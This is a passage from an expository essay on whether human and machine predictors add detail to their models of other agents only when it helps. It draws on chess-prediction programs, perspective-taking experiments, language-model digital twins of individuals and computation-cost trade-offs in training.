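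They also tried adding search to Maia itself. Before choosing a move, the program examined 10 possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores lines that look promising. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, so they left search out.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, got the opposite result with the same Maia networks. What matters is how far the search may move the prediction away from what people usually play. In this kind of search, the program ends up with move probabilities *π* that approximately maximise

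$$\sum_a Q(a)\,\pi(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

Here *p* is the network's forecast of human moves, *Q*(*a*) is how well move *a* turns out in the search, and *λ* sets the penalty for departing from *p*. The prediction stays at *p* when *λ* is very large and becomes the best move the program has found when *λ* is very small. Jacob and colleagues explored 50 continuations per move and varied *λ*. The table shows the percentage of moves predicted correctly.

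| Players | No search | Search, best setting | Search, weakest tie to human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

Search improved predictions by 1.1 points for the strongest chess players and by 0.2 for the weakest, with a standard error of about 0.1. Jacob and colleagues think the gain was larger for stronger players because they plan more deeply. The best setting for stronger players also tied the search less closely to human moves, so small differences in value between moves counted for more. Maia's predictions got worse with search in 2020, probably because that search was tied too weakly to human moves, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

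### Allie: search set by human thinking time

Allie, a chess program described in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to refinement on demand. It searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 91 million human blitz games played on Lichess in 2022, sampled to represent all skill levels about equally. It uses the moves so far and both players' ratings to predict the next move, how many seconds a person would spend on it, and who will win. The correlation between predicted and actual thinking times is 0.70.

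The number of continuations it explores is

$$N = \lfloor c \cdot t \rfloor$$

where *t* is the predicted thinking time, the brackets mean rounding down, and *c* is a constant chosen so that *N* averages 50. If the average predicted time were 5 seconds, *c* would be 10, so a recapture that takes a person 1 second would get 10 continuations and a 20-second problem would get 200.

Zhang and colleagues tested Allie on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against five systems: four versions of Allie, and the version of Maia closest to the opponent's rating. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75%. For each group of opponents, the researchers compared the system's rating, estimated from its results, with the opponents' average rating. The table leaves out a version of Allie that always played as if it were a grandmaster.

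| System | Average gap in strength (Elo) | Rating achieved against 2500-rated players | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 2138 | 51.6% |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 2136 | 55.7% |
| Allie, about 50 continuations every move | 80 | 2318 | 55.9% |
| Allie, search set by thinking time | 49 | 2528 | 55.9% |

Setting the amount of search by thinking time cut the average gap to 49 points. A player with a 49-point advantage should score about 57%, so these games were close to even. But this version of Allie predicted moves no better than the one with a fixed amount of search, and both beat the version without search by only 0.2 percentage points. Search improved predictions only for players rated about 2300 or higher.

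A program can match a player's strength without predicting her moves because a few moves decide most games. If Allie gives away a piece once in 40 moves, its prediction accuracy falls by at most 2.5 percentage points, but it will often lose the game. Without search, Allie made blunders that strong players don't make, and it scored only 11% against opponents rated above 2400. Adaptive search removed many of these errors, so the extra detail helped a lot in predicting who would win the game but very little in predicting the next move.

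The tests of Maia and Allie both leave out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, so they don't show how well search predicts people under severe time pressure. They also count only whether the move predicted as most likely matched the one played, so they miss improvements in the other probabilities. Jacob and colleagues measured the whole distribution and found that search improved it too, after they adjusted the search's output.

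### Agents who plan badly

In chess, a general network trained on millions of games captures most human mistakes, so simulating how players plan adds little. Without such training data, a model of how people go wrong may matter more. Alanqary and colleagues modeled an agent that can confuse its goal, plan too few steps ahead or slip when acting, and tested the model by comparing its inferences about an agent's goal with people's.

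In one experiment, 18 people (after two exclusions) watched 16 animations of an agent going through a maze to reach one of three gems, some behind locked doors. In the other, 27 people each watched 10 of 16 animations of an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Some agents made no mistakes, and the others made a particular kind of mistake. The animations paused at intervals so that people could choose the most likely goal or goals, and people earned more money for giving the true goal a higher probability.

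The comparison models were versions with one kind of mistake removed and the standard noisy rational choice model, which plans perfectly and slips only in single actions. The full model matched people best overall, with correlations of 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. In one maze, the short-sighted agent spends its key on the first of two doors and gets stuck at the second. As soon as the first door opened, both people and the full model inferred that the agent wanted the gem behind the two doors, while noisy rational choice shifted towards another gem that needed no key. When an agent who wanted "pear" stacked "paer", noisy rational choice rated "reap" as the more likely goal because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

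But the full model didn't match people best on every kind of mistake. When the agent in the maze took only a few false steps, the models with only action noise matched people slightly better. With the blocks, noisy rational choice also did well on agents who planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this is because those agents had to undo only one or two actions, which looks much like a slip. A more detailed account of planning is therefore useful mainly when poor planning leads to a long detour or leaves the agent stuck.

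The researchers designed these animations to include particular mistakes, so the results don't show how often such mistakes happen. They also tuned each model to the same human answers they scored it on, which favours models with more adjustable parameters, though the full model still kept its lead across most of the settings they tried. The models predicted what people infer about an agent, not what the agent does next.

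### Simulating particular people with language models

The largest tests of whether detail about individuals improves predictions use language models to imitate real people. A digital twin is a language model that is given information about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. The coarser alternative gives the model only the person's demographics, such as age, sex, education and political party.

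Early results suggested that more detail improves predictions. Park and colleagues' *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) used transcripts of two-hour interviews to build simulated versions, or twins, of the people interviewed. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these twins predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, with a normalised accuracy of 0.83. Normalised accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers when asked again. Adding survey answers raised it to 0.86, while using demographics alone gave 0.74. For economic games, the interview twins reached only 0.66.

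The public dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) made a wider test possible, with answers from over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. Twins built from these answers had an accuracy of 72% on questions held back from them, or 88% after the same normalisation. This measure gives partial credit for answers close to the person's own. The test didn't include twins built only from demographics, so it didn't show whether the 500 answers had helped.

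Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made the missing comparison. They invited people from the same dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm, and had each person's twin answer the same questions. Accuracy was again 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome.

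| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Compared with demographics, the 500 answers improved the correlation but did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two demographically similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4. The model might answer 3 for both from demographics, and 3 and 5 from full profiles. Its average error is 1 point either way, but only the answers from full profiles put the two people in the right order.

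The gain was small in nats. For roughly normal answers and properly rescaled predictions, a correlation of *r* reduces log loss by −½ ln(1 − *r*²). That is 0.011 nats at 0.145 and 0.020 at 0.197, so adding about 128,000 characters of personal detail reduced log loss by around 0.009 nats per answer. A summary a tenth as long worked about as well. The detail helped much more on some questions. For one measure of feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, a gain of about 0.18 nats.

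Peng and colleagues conclude that the profiles contain only limited information about how people answer these questions. They also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the same profiles and the real answers of up to 650 other participants, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Estimation error may account for part of the shortfall, since 650 people are not many for a profile with hundreds of items. The main results came from GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and the newer models they tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

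The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion, which it is for anyone who wants a simulated population. For forecasting, it is partly to be expected, because a predictor with weak information about each person does best by staying near the average. Another fault, which matters for prediction as well, is that the twins tended to get factual questions right where their human counterparts didn't. Their profiles included those people's scores on reasoning tests, but this detail did not stop the model from answering as a well-informed, sensible agent.

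One reason the interviews helped so much more than the 500 answers is that the two studies measured different things. Park and colleagues computed correlations across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues computed them across people for each question, which tests whether the model can tell people apart. Peng and colleagues also note that outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions, because the data aren't public. This overlap matters because a profile helps most when it nearly contains the answer, and the studies by Peng and colleagues used new questions.

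Later work also gives reason to doubt high accuracy scores. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's questionnaire answers from their own writing or from their measured personality traits. Models often achieved low average error by giving answers close to the population average or to their own default. Only a few combinations of model and trait showed real prediction of individuals, most clearly with GPT-4.

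Detail can also make predictions about groups worse. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) compared the differences between party supporters in models' answers with the differences in people's own answers. Adding a free-text description of each person made some models more accurate and others less accurate, so a profile that improves the average answer can still distort a difference between groups.

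### Which questions gained

Across these studies, detail helped most when it corrected an error that the coarse model consistently makes in the same direction. A model that assumes good planning and full knowledge keeps mispredicting an agent who plans too few steps ahead and gets stuck, or a person who doesn't know where the exit is in Pöppel and Kopp's mazes. AutoToM's biggest gain over a standard POMDP came on questions about a mental state that the POMDP omits. By contrast, a little noise in the coarse model already accounts for brief slips.

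Personal detail improved predictions more for questions that compare people than for questions about one person's exact answer. Even for comparisons, it helped little unless the profile touched on the subject of the question, as the example of lacking control suggests. Simulating search improved predictions of strong chess players but hardly helped with weak ones. This fits the idea that simulation is useful when the person's own thinking determines the outcome and the coarse model has not already learned the results of that thinking.

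In the other cases, whether more detail helped depended on how much data the predictor had on the individual. With records of hundreds of similar choices by one person, a predictor can model her habits, and Maia4All could do so with fewer because it had learned from other players. For a stranger, the most useful detail is probably what she knows, since the predictor may be able to infer that from where she has been. Estimating her temperament would take many observations, and a forecast based on people like her would often be about as good.

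## Do people switch between simple and detailed models of each other?

People have limited time and attention for predicting each other, so their behaviour can show whether a predictor with such limits adjusts its level of detail. Someone who uses a simple model of other people by default should sometimes overlook what another person knows. If she adds detail when she needs it, she should make this mistake less often when the stakes are higher or when the simple model has just failed.

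### Forgetting what the speaker can see

Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, argued that adults don't reliably use their understanding of other minds when they interpret what people do. In their game, a director tells a listener which objects to move around a grid. The listener first hides an object in a bag, so he knows the director can't see it. Some of her instructions fit the hidden object better than the visible one she means. For example, she might ask for "the tape", meaning a cassette they can both see, when the bag holds a roll of tape. Listeners often assumed she meant the hidden object, and some tried to move the bag. They did this even when they thought the director had a false belief about what was in it.

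The effect is large and easy to reproduce. In *The division of labor in communication*, Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018) ran an online version with the original wording, in which curtains hid some cells of the grid from the director. Listeners moved the hidden object on 51% of trials where the instruction was ambiguous, slightly more often than in the original.

One explanation is that people start from their own point of view and then correct for the other person's, stopping when the answer seems good enough. This closely resembles refinement on demand. The listener assumes by default that the director sees what the listener sees, and working out her actual view takes extra effort. People make more of these egocentric errors when they have to do another task at the same time, which supports this explanation. But several eye-tracking experiments found that listeners respond to the speaker's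 view from the earliest moments, before they should have had time to correct anything.

Psychologists also disagree about where the difficulty lies. In one version of the game, adults made more errors when they had to follow the speaker's perspective than when they had to follow an arbitrary rule, which suggests that using another person's view is hard in itself. Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *Error rate on the director's task*, found that errors depended on whether the listener had to take another perspective but not on which type of perspective it was. If harder perspectives needed more effort, we might expect the type to matter. General mental control accounts for some of the errors. In *Cognitive Mechanisms of Perspective-Taking Across Adulthood*, an eye-tracking study, it explained part of the effect of age on performance in the game, but older adults still showed more egocentric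 bias after the researchers allowed for it. Samuel and Cole (2025), in *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, cite some evidence from a computerised version of the game that practice may also help.

### A fast system and a slow system

In 2009, the psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two separate systems for reasoning about beliefs. One is fast and takes little effort but can represent only a few kinds of fact about other minds. The other is slow and demanding but can represent any belief a person can put into words. If this is right, people switch between two models instead of adding detail to one.

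Butterfill and Apperly, in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, describe what the fast system might contain. It records which objects a person has come across and where she last came across them, and it predicts that she will act as if they were still there. It doesn't represent beliefs as such. Suppose a woman leaves her keys on the hall table and her husband moves them to a drawer while she is out. The fast system correctly predicts that she will go to the table. Butterfill and Apperly suggest that infants, chimpanzees, scrub-jays and adults under mental load may all track other minds in this way.

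The theory predicts that quick, effortless responses, which rely on this shortcut, will miss mistakes about identity, however simple the scene is. Suppose the woman's neighbour has left an identical set of keys on a chair, and she sees them and takes them for her own. To predict that she will pick them up, an observer has to represent that she thinks of them as hers. A record of objects and places isn't enough, because it lists her own keys on the table and the neighbour's keys on the chair.

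Much of the support for a fast system came from experiments in which people seemed to track beliefs without trying. In a 2010 experiment, adults watched videos of a ball rolling behind a screen while a cartoon character looked on, and pressed a key if the ball was there when the screen came down. They were faster when the character would have expected the ball, although his belief had no bearing on their task. In 2015, other researchers repeated the experiment and got the same pattern, but they traced it to the procedure. As an attention check, participants also had to press a key when the character left, which he did at different times in different videos. When the researchers made the timing the same, the effect disappeared. Several laboratories have also failed to replicate the finding that people look in advance to where someone with a false belief would search.

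The researchers who found the timing problem said their results weren't conclusive evidence against automatic belief tracking. Supporters of the theory reply that people have several systems for reading minds, so tracking may sometimes look automatic and sometimes not. This reply makes the theory hard to test with experiments that only measure whether tracking is automatic, because either result would fit. The prediction about identity is a better test, since a single system that varies its effort gives no reason to expect a specific failure to track beliefs about identity.

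### Sharing the effort between two people

Hawkins and colleagues explain the errors in the director's game differently. They assume that taking another person's view requires effort, and that people decide how much effort to make based on how much they expect the other person to make. If the director describes things carefully, the listener usually doesn't need to consider which objects the director can't see.

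Suppose the director wants the listener to pick object *o* and knows that he may see an object *h* that a curtain hides from her. She chooses a description *u* that scores well on

$$w \sum_h P(h)\,\ln P_L(o \mid u, C \cup h) + (1-w)\,\ln P_L(o \mid u, C) - \text{cost}(u)$$

*C* is the set of objects they can both see, and *P_L* is the probability that the listener picks the right object. The weight *w* is how much she takes his view into account. At *w* = 0 she assumes he sees only what she sees, and at *w* = 1 she fully accounts for what the curtain may hide.

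Suppose that objects come in four shapes, four colours and four textures, and that the hidden object is equally likely to be any of the 63 that differ from the target. If the director says "the square", there is a 24% chance that the hidden object is also a square. When it is, a listener who ignores the director's view would choose wrongly half the time, so the overall error rate is 12%. Saying "the blue square" reduces this to about 2%, and adding the texture reduces it to zero. The longer descriptions are unnecessary if the listener always remembers what the director can't see.

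The amount of effort is the weight that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{listener picks the right object})\right] - \beta w$$

where *β* is the cost of effort. When *β* is zero, both people should take full account of each other's view. In Hawkins and colleagues' simulations with *β* = 0.1, the best weight was 0.33 for the director and 0.55 for the listener. The director's wording changes only at certain weights. She adds the colour at 0.235 and the texture at 0.325, and any effort between those points makes no difference to what she says. Her best weight is therefore just above a threshold. In this model, effort varies smoothly but behaviour changes in jumps.

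In the first experiment, 83 pairs of people played a simplified game through a chat box. On some trials, curtains hid two cells of the grid from the director, who knew that the listener could see behind them. Directors allowed for objects they couldn't see. When the shape alone picked out the target among the visible objects, they used 1.25 more words on average if there were curtains. A visible object with the same shape as the target had a smaller effect, adding 0.56 words when there were no curtains.

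But when Hawkins and colleagues fitted the weight to these descriptions, it came out close to 1. The theory's distinctive claim is that people settle on an intermediate weight, which this experiment didn't show. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the game was too easy for effort to matter. That is plausible, since listeners chose wrongly on only 2.5% of trials, but nobody measured effort separately, so a weight near 1 could always be explained by low effort.

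The second experiment reused the original objects with 116 pairs. On the critical trials, some directors sent the original scripted instructions and others wrote their own. Listeners made errors on 51% of these trials with the script and 20% without it, because directors who wrote their own gave descriptions that fitted the target much better than the hidden object. An earlier conference paper from the same project, *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, had called the listeners' apparent failures successes. The later paper says that the errors are real but needn't be failures to reason about other minds. A listener who expects a helpful director can reasonably save effort, and the script broke that expectation.

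Across both groups, the error rate fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the drop to listeners trying harder once they saw that the directors were less helpful than expected, much as a surprise trigger adds detail to a model after bad predictions. But both players were also told whenever the listener made a mistake and asked to try again, so listeners may have just learned to avoid hidden objects, which doesn't require a better model of the director.

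A similar doubt applies to the directors. With everyday objects, nobody could list everything that might be behind a curtain. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that directors might treat a curtain as a general cue to say more, without thinking about particular hidden objects at all. This rule takes little effort and gives much the same descriptions as a detailed model of the listener, so people who adapt to what others know may be using a better simple rule instead of a more detailed model.

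### Thinking one more step ahead of an opponent

Economists have studied the same trade-off in games where players have to guess what an opponent will do. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2014, published 2016), Alaoui and Penta propose that a player keeps reasoning as long as the next step is worth the mental effort.

The experiment used a number game. Two players each announce a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who announces exactly one less than her opponent gets 20 extra tokens, and if they tie, each gets 10 extra. A player who doesn't think about her opponent says 20. With one step of reasoning, she realizes that her opponent may say 20, so she says 19. With two steps she says 18, and so on down to 11.

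If *v*(*k*) is the value of the *k*th step and *c*(*k*) is its mental cost, the player stops at the first *k* where

$$c(k) \le v(k) \quad \text{and} \quad c(k+1) > v(k+1)$$

A player weighs the value of another step of reasoning, which depends on the payoffs, against the effort it takes, which depends on her ability. She considers only the next step because she can't know what she would learn from later ones. Later steps can also take less effort. A player who notices the pattern after a few steps can follow it to 11 with little extra thought, so a small increase in the reward may take her from three or four steps to the end.

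A player's choice depends on both how many steps she can reason and how many she expects her opponent to take. Suppose she could reason four steps, to 16, but believes that her opponent will stop after one step and say 19. She should then say 18. In general, she plays at her own depth or one level above the depth she expects from her opponent, whichever is lower. She may therefore choose differently against a stronger opponent even though her own reasoning ability hasn't changed.

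Alaoui and Penta tested this with 120 students in Barcelona. They divided half of them by subject, into humanities students and maths and science students, and the other half by test score. Each student played someone from the same group and someone from the other group. In a third version, for example, a maths student played against the number a humanities student had chosen when facing another humanities student. This changes what the maths student should think the opponent expected, but not the opponent's ability. The students also played all three versions with a larger reward for undercutting the opponent by exactly one.

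Alaoui and Penta report that students' choices reflected more steps of reasoning when the reward was larger and when they thought their opponent was more sophisticated. The opponent's identity mattered more when rewards were low. The results from the version with replaced opponents also fitted the theory, so students seem to have considered both the opponent's ability and what the opponent expected.

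The effect of stakes is harder to interpret. In these versions the reward rose for both players, so a student might have played a lower number because she expected her opponent to think harder, even if she did no more thinking herself. A larger reward also makes lower numbers more worthwhile, whatever the opponent's reasoning. Leaving ties aside, announcing 17 instead of 20 gives up 3 tokens for a chance at the extra reward. With a reward of 20 tokens, this is worthwhile if the chance that the opponent says 18 is above 15%. With a reward of 80, a chance of just under 4% is enough. A student unsure what her opponent will do could therefore choose lower numbers without reasoning any further. The effect of the opponent's identity doesn't have this problem, since the payoffs stay the same, but it only shows which opponent the students had in mind and doesn't measure how much effort they spent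 on modelling her.

Alaoui and Penta say that players behave as if they weighed the benefit of further reasoning against the effort, but don't claim that players actually calculate this. Their account leaves open what signal makes a player stop reasoning.

### Chess players think longer where it helps

Chess provides much more data on whether people spend their thinking time well. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 12.5 million games from Lichess. For each position, they measured how much a player could gain by thinking:

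$$\Delta U = U(\text{best move after deep search}) - U(\text{move chosen after shallow search})$$

Stockfish chose both moves, searching 15 levels deep for the first and only one for the second. *U* is the chance of winning after a move, as estimated by the deep search. Δ*U* is large if, for example, the shallow search chooses to take a pawn and the deep search shows that this allows checkmate. It is zero if both searches choose the same move.

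At all 11 time limits, players took longer when thinking could add more to their chance of winning (higher Δ*U*). In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on average on positions where thinking could add 0.4 to that chance than on positions where it could add nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players.

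This measure assumes that the player already knows what the deep search will find. Russek and colleagues therefore calculated a second measure, the gain a player should expect when uncertain how each move would turn out. It is high when several moves look about equally good and any of them could prove much better or worse. The expected gain predicted thinking time better than the actual gain. Players also thought longer when the expected gain was high but the shallow choice turned out to be best all along. This is what we should see if the choice to think longer is made before the answer is known, as it must be with any practical trigger. However, people take longer over difficult choices in many tasks, which could account for some of the pattern. Players also adjusted imperfectly to the clock. Given the value of their remaining time, they should have sped up steadily as it ran down, but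 they moved slowest in the middle of the game.

These results concern how people plan their own moves, not how they model other people. A player who looks further ahead considers more of her opponent's replies, but she may assume that he will find the best ones. The data don't show whether she thinks about his particular habits or what he is likely to overlook. They do help explain why the chess program Allie, which searches more where it predicts a person would think longer, focuses its search on positions that matter.

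### Varying effort or switching between two modes

The evidence is fairly strong that people adjust how much they think when they plan their own actions, but weaker that they do so when they model each other. It is harder still to tell whether they adjust gradually or switch between two distinct ways of thinking, because both can produce the same averages.

An average error rate in the director's game can't show whether listeners give the director's view partial weight on every trial or switch between ignoring it and taking full account of it. Suppose that an instruction fits the visible object and the hidden one equally well. In the simplest version of Hawkins and colleagues' model, a listener who gives the director's view a weight of *w* then picks the hidden object with probability (1 − *w*)/2. If the error rate fell from 43% to 30%, the weight would have risen from 0.14 to 0.40. But the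 same error rates would result if listeners took full account of the director's view on 14% of trials at first and on 40% later, and ignored it on the rest. These weights are only illustrative, because the actual instructions weren't all equally ambiguous.

Abrupt changes in behaviour don't settle whether people switch between simple and detailed models either. A director whose effort rises smoothly still adds a whole word at once, and a player in the number game who notices the pattern can jump from a few steps of reasoning to the end. In both models, a single process with gradually changing effort produces behaviour that looks like a switch.

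Evidence from within a single trial is more useful. In the scripted version of the director's game, listeners who chose correctly still kept the mouse over the hidden object for longer when it fitted the instruction than when it didn't. This and the eye-tracking results suggest that listeners gave some weight to both their own view and the director's in the same trial. A supporter of the two-systems theory could answer that both systems run at once and compete. The theory would have better support if, as it predicts, people's quick responses kept missing other people's mistakes about identity at any stakes and only slow, deliberate answers caught them. If raising the stakes instead gradually reduced every kind of error together, a single system with adjustable effort would be the simpler explanation.

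Like Lieder and Griffiths, Hawkins and colleagues doubt that people work out the best amount of effort from scratch each time. They suggest that people may learn it over many partners and then adjust it slightly for the current one. This would be a form of amortisation, which means doing demanding computation during learning so that a quick lookup can replace it later.

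## Would a predictor trained with limited computing power learn to switch?

Training lowers a predictor's log loss and, in some setups, the computation it uses. A predictor can keep both low by switching between coarse and fine models of agents. But simpler mechanisms can sometimes do about as well, and training may produce those first.

### What each policy costs on average

A learner faces the same trade-off between log loss and computation as the ideal rule does for one query, but averaged over all its queries. Suppose 5% of queries are hard for the coarse model, perhaps because they concern someone who hasn't heard that a shop has closed. The coarse model loses 0.1 nats on an easy query and 1.5 on a hard one. The fine model loses 0.1 nats on an easy query and 0.2 on a hard one, but each run uses computation equivalent to 0.4 nats of loss. The coarse model's running time is small enough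 to ignore.

| Policy | Log loss | Computation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coarse | 0.170 | 0 | 0.170 |
| Always fine | 0.105 | 0.400 | 0.505 |
| Perfect switching | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.125 |
| Trigger that catches 80% of hard queries and fires on 5% of easy ones | 0.118 | 0.035 | 0.153 |

Always running the fine model is by far the worst policy, because 95% of the runs improve nothing. Perfect switching beats the coarse model by 0.045 nats per query, but the imperfect trigger keeps only 0.017 nats of that gain. Easy queries outnumber hard ones by 19 to 1, so false alarms reduce the gain by 0.019 nats, about twice as much as missed hard queries do.

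In general, switching beats the coarse model when

$$h\,d\,(G - c) > (1-h)\,f\,c + t$$

Here *h* is the share of queries that are hard, *d* is the share of hard queries that the trigger catches, and *f* is the share of easy queries on which it fires by mistake. *G* is the log loss that the fine model saves on a hard query (1.3 in the example), *c* is the compute penalty for a fine run, and *t* is the compute penalty for checking each query. If *t* is zero, this trigger helps only when more than about 2.7% of queries are hard. Above about 68%, running the fine model every time is better.

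Switching does only slightly better than never refining when the trigger fires on 5% of easy queries. If it fired on 10%, the predictor would do slightly better by never refining. Even at 5%, switching helps only if checking a query takes no more than about 4% of the computation of a fine run.

Training also has to reach this policy from a worse one. A fine run helps on a hard query only if the fine model's loss there is below 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 nats. Early in training the loss may still be 1.4, so each run makes the total 0.3 nats worse. Training then pushes the trigger towards never firing, and a fine model that never runs doesn't improve. The predictor could keep using only the coarse model permanently, even though switching would eventually do better. A trainer can avoid this by setting the computation penalty to zero at first, or by training the fine model separately.

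### Policies that compete with switching

Amortisation is probably the strongest alternative to switching. If the same kinds of hard query keep coming up, the predictor can learn their answers in training and give them later without running the detailed model. A chess network, for instance, could learn to recognise a knight fork from the arrangement of the pieces without calculating the moves that follow.

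Suppose that half of the hard queries are of recurring kinds, and the coarse model learns to answer them with a loss of 0.2. Its average loss falls from 0.170 to 0.138, which is already better than the imperfect trigger. Only 2.5% of queries are still hard, below the 2.7% at which the trigger becomes worthwhile, so switching no longer helps.

Amortisation also takes computation, but during training. If a kind of query takes 10,000 fine runs to learn, the predictor will have saved that much computation after about 10,000 later queries of that kind. So amortisation suits widely used systems and common situations, but it doesn't help with queries unlike anything in training.

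Another possibility is to use one intermediate model for every query. Suppose it includes a belief variable for every agent, has a computation penalty of 0.02 nats per query, and loses 0.6 nats on hard queries. The average total penalty is then 0.145 nats, again lower than the trigger's. At that accuracy, the intermediate model is competitive only if it adds less than about 7% of the computation of a fine run.

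Finally, the predictor can accept the errors, which is the best policy if hard queries are rare or hard to recognise. The four policies can have similar average losses, but they differ in how a predictor behaves on particular queries:

| Policy | Computation on hard queries | Loss on familiar hard queries | Loss on new kinds of hard query | Effect of capping computation at the level of an easy query |
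|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Higher than on easy ones | Low | Low, if the trigger fires | Much worse on hard queries only |
| Amortisation | Same | Low | High | None |
| One intermediate model | Same | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| Accepting errors | Same | High | High | None |

A real predictor could mix these policies. It might amortise common cases, refine some rare ones and get the rest wrong.

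### Where a transformer has to economise

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, passes every token through the same layers. For texts of the same length, a standard transformer uses as much computation to predict an obvious next word as to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story. Leaving out detail on an easy query therefore saves no time within one pass.

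In the example, this amounts to setting the penalty for a fine run to zero. Always running the fine model then gives 0.105, compared with 0.118 for the imperfect trigger. If the fine model fits in the network, skipping it saves no time.

A single pass limits capacity because the network has a fixed number of parameters to store what it has learned and a fixed number of activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) to represent the current situation. A detailed agent model uses capacity that another skill could use. The number of layers also limits how many steps can run in sequence, so a simulation with several hundred sequential steps doesn't fit in one pass through 80 layers.

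A predictor may be able to track several agents with far fewer numbers than a joint estimate requires. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained small transformers on sequences produced by interacting automata, simple machines that respond to inputs according to a hidden internal state. In one experiment, the automata passed signals around a ring, and each had three hidden states and three possible actions. One joint estimate for *N* automata needs 9^*N* − 1 numbers, while a separate estimate for each needs only 8*N* in total. For five automata, the joint estimate needs 59,048 numbers and the separate estimates need 40.

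With three or more automata, the number of dimensions that the trained networks used was within one of the number for separate estimates. In a related experiment with two automata, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the network's estimate of one automaton with an estimate from another sequence. The prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one implied by the substituted estimate, so the network was using these estimates.

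The saving shrinks when the network has less information. For another pair of automata, hiding the actions of one raised the number of dimensions needed from 8 to about 22, and the trained networks used about 27 instead of 16. A predictor of people rarely has access to everything they say and do to each other, so it may seldom get the full saving. These automata also have no goals or beliefs, and the experiments didn't test whether a network drops its estimates when a query doesn't need them.

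The amount of computation can vary when a network runs for more than one pass. A reasoning model writes intermediate text before it answers, using about one pass per token. A recurrent network can repeat the same layers as often as necessary. In both cases the trainer decides whether to penalize extra steps.

### Penalties on length and on running time

Theories of learning often describe a learner by its prior, meaning how strongly it favours each possible model before it sees any data. The best-known prior for general prediction, due to Ray Solomonoff, gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, regardless of how long the program takes to run.

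Suppose the program for the fine model takes 10,000 bits, the coarse model 1,000 and the trigger 200. Switching needs all three, or 11,200 bits, and has an average loss of 0.118 nats. The fine model alone is shorter and has a loss of only 0.105, so a learner whose only penalty is on program length never selects switching. With little data it selects the coarse model. After about 96,000 queries it moves to the fine one, whose accuracy has by then made up for its 9,000 extra bits. It then simulates everyone in detail, even on queries where the detail is useless.

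Whether a penalty on running time would lead a predictor to learn to switch depends on the form of the penalty. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the time adds one bit. If a fine run takes 1,000 times as long as a coarse one, the imperfect trigger reduces total running time by a factor of about 11. That lowers the measure by 3.5 bits, far less than the 1,200 bits that the coarse model and the trigger add to the program's length. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which builds on Levin's idea, treats running time in a similar way.

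A predictor would learn to switch only if the penalty grew with every run, like the 0.4 nats in the example. With that penalty, the fine model alone has a total loss of 0.505 nats per query, and switching makes up for its extra length after about 2,400 queries. Compared with the coarse model alone, switching saves only 0.017 nats per query and needs 10,200 more bits, so it becomes better only after about 416,000 queries. These program lengths are invented, but the order of events doesn't depend much on them. A penalty on length alone leads to detail everywhere, a logarithmic penalty on time changes little, and a penalty per run can eventually lead to switching.

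Training a neural network doesn't follow any of these priors exactly. A transformer's layers limit how long one pass can take but don't penalize using more time within that limit. Recurrent networks and reasoning models can be trained with a penalty for taking longer.

### Networks that learn how long to compute

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added such a price. His networks repeat the same computation on each input until a small extra unit, which learns during training, signals a stop. The quantity that training minimises is

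$$\hat{L} = L + \tau P$$

where *L* is the ordinary loss, *P* is approximately the total number of steps, and *τ* is the price of a step. Without a price, Graves notes, the network will tend to compute for as long as it can. He chose a price by hand because finding the least computation that solves a problem is, in general, impossible.

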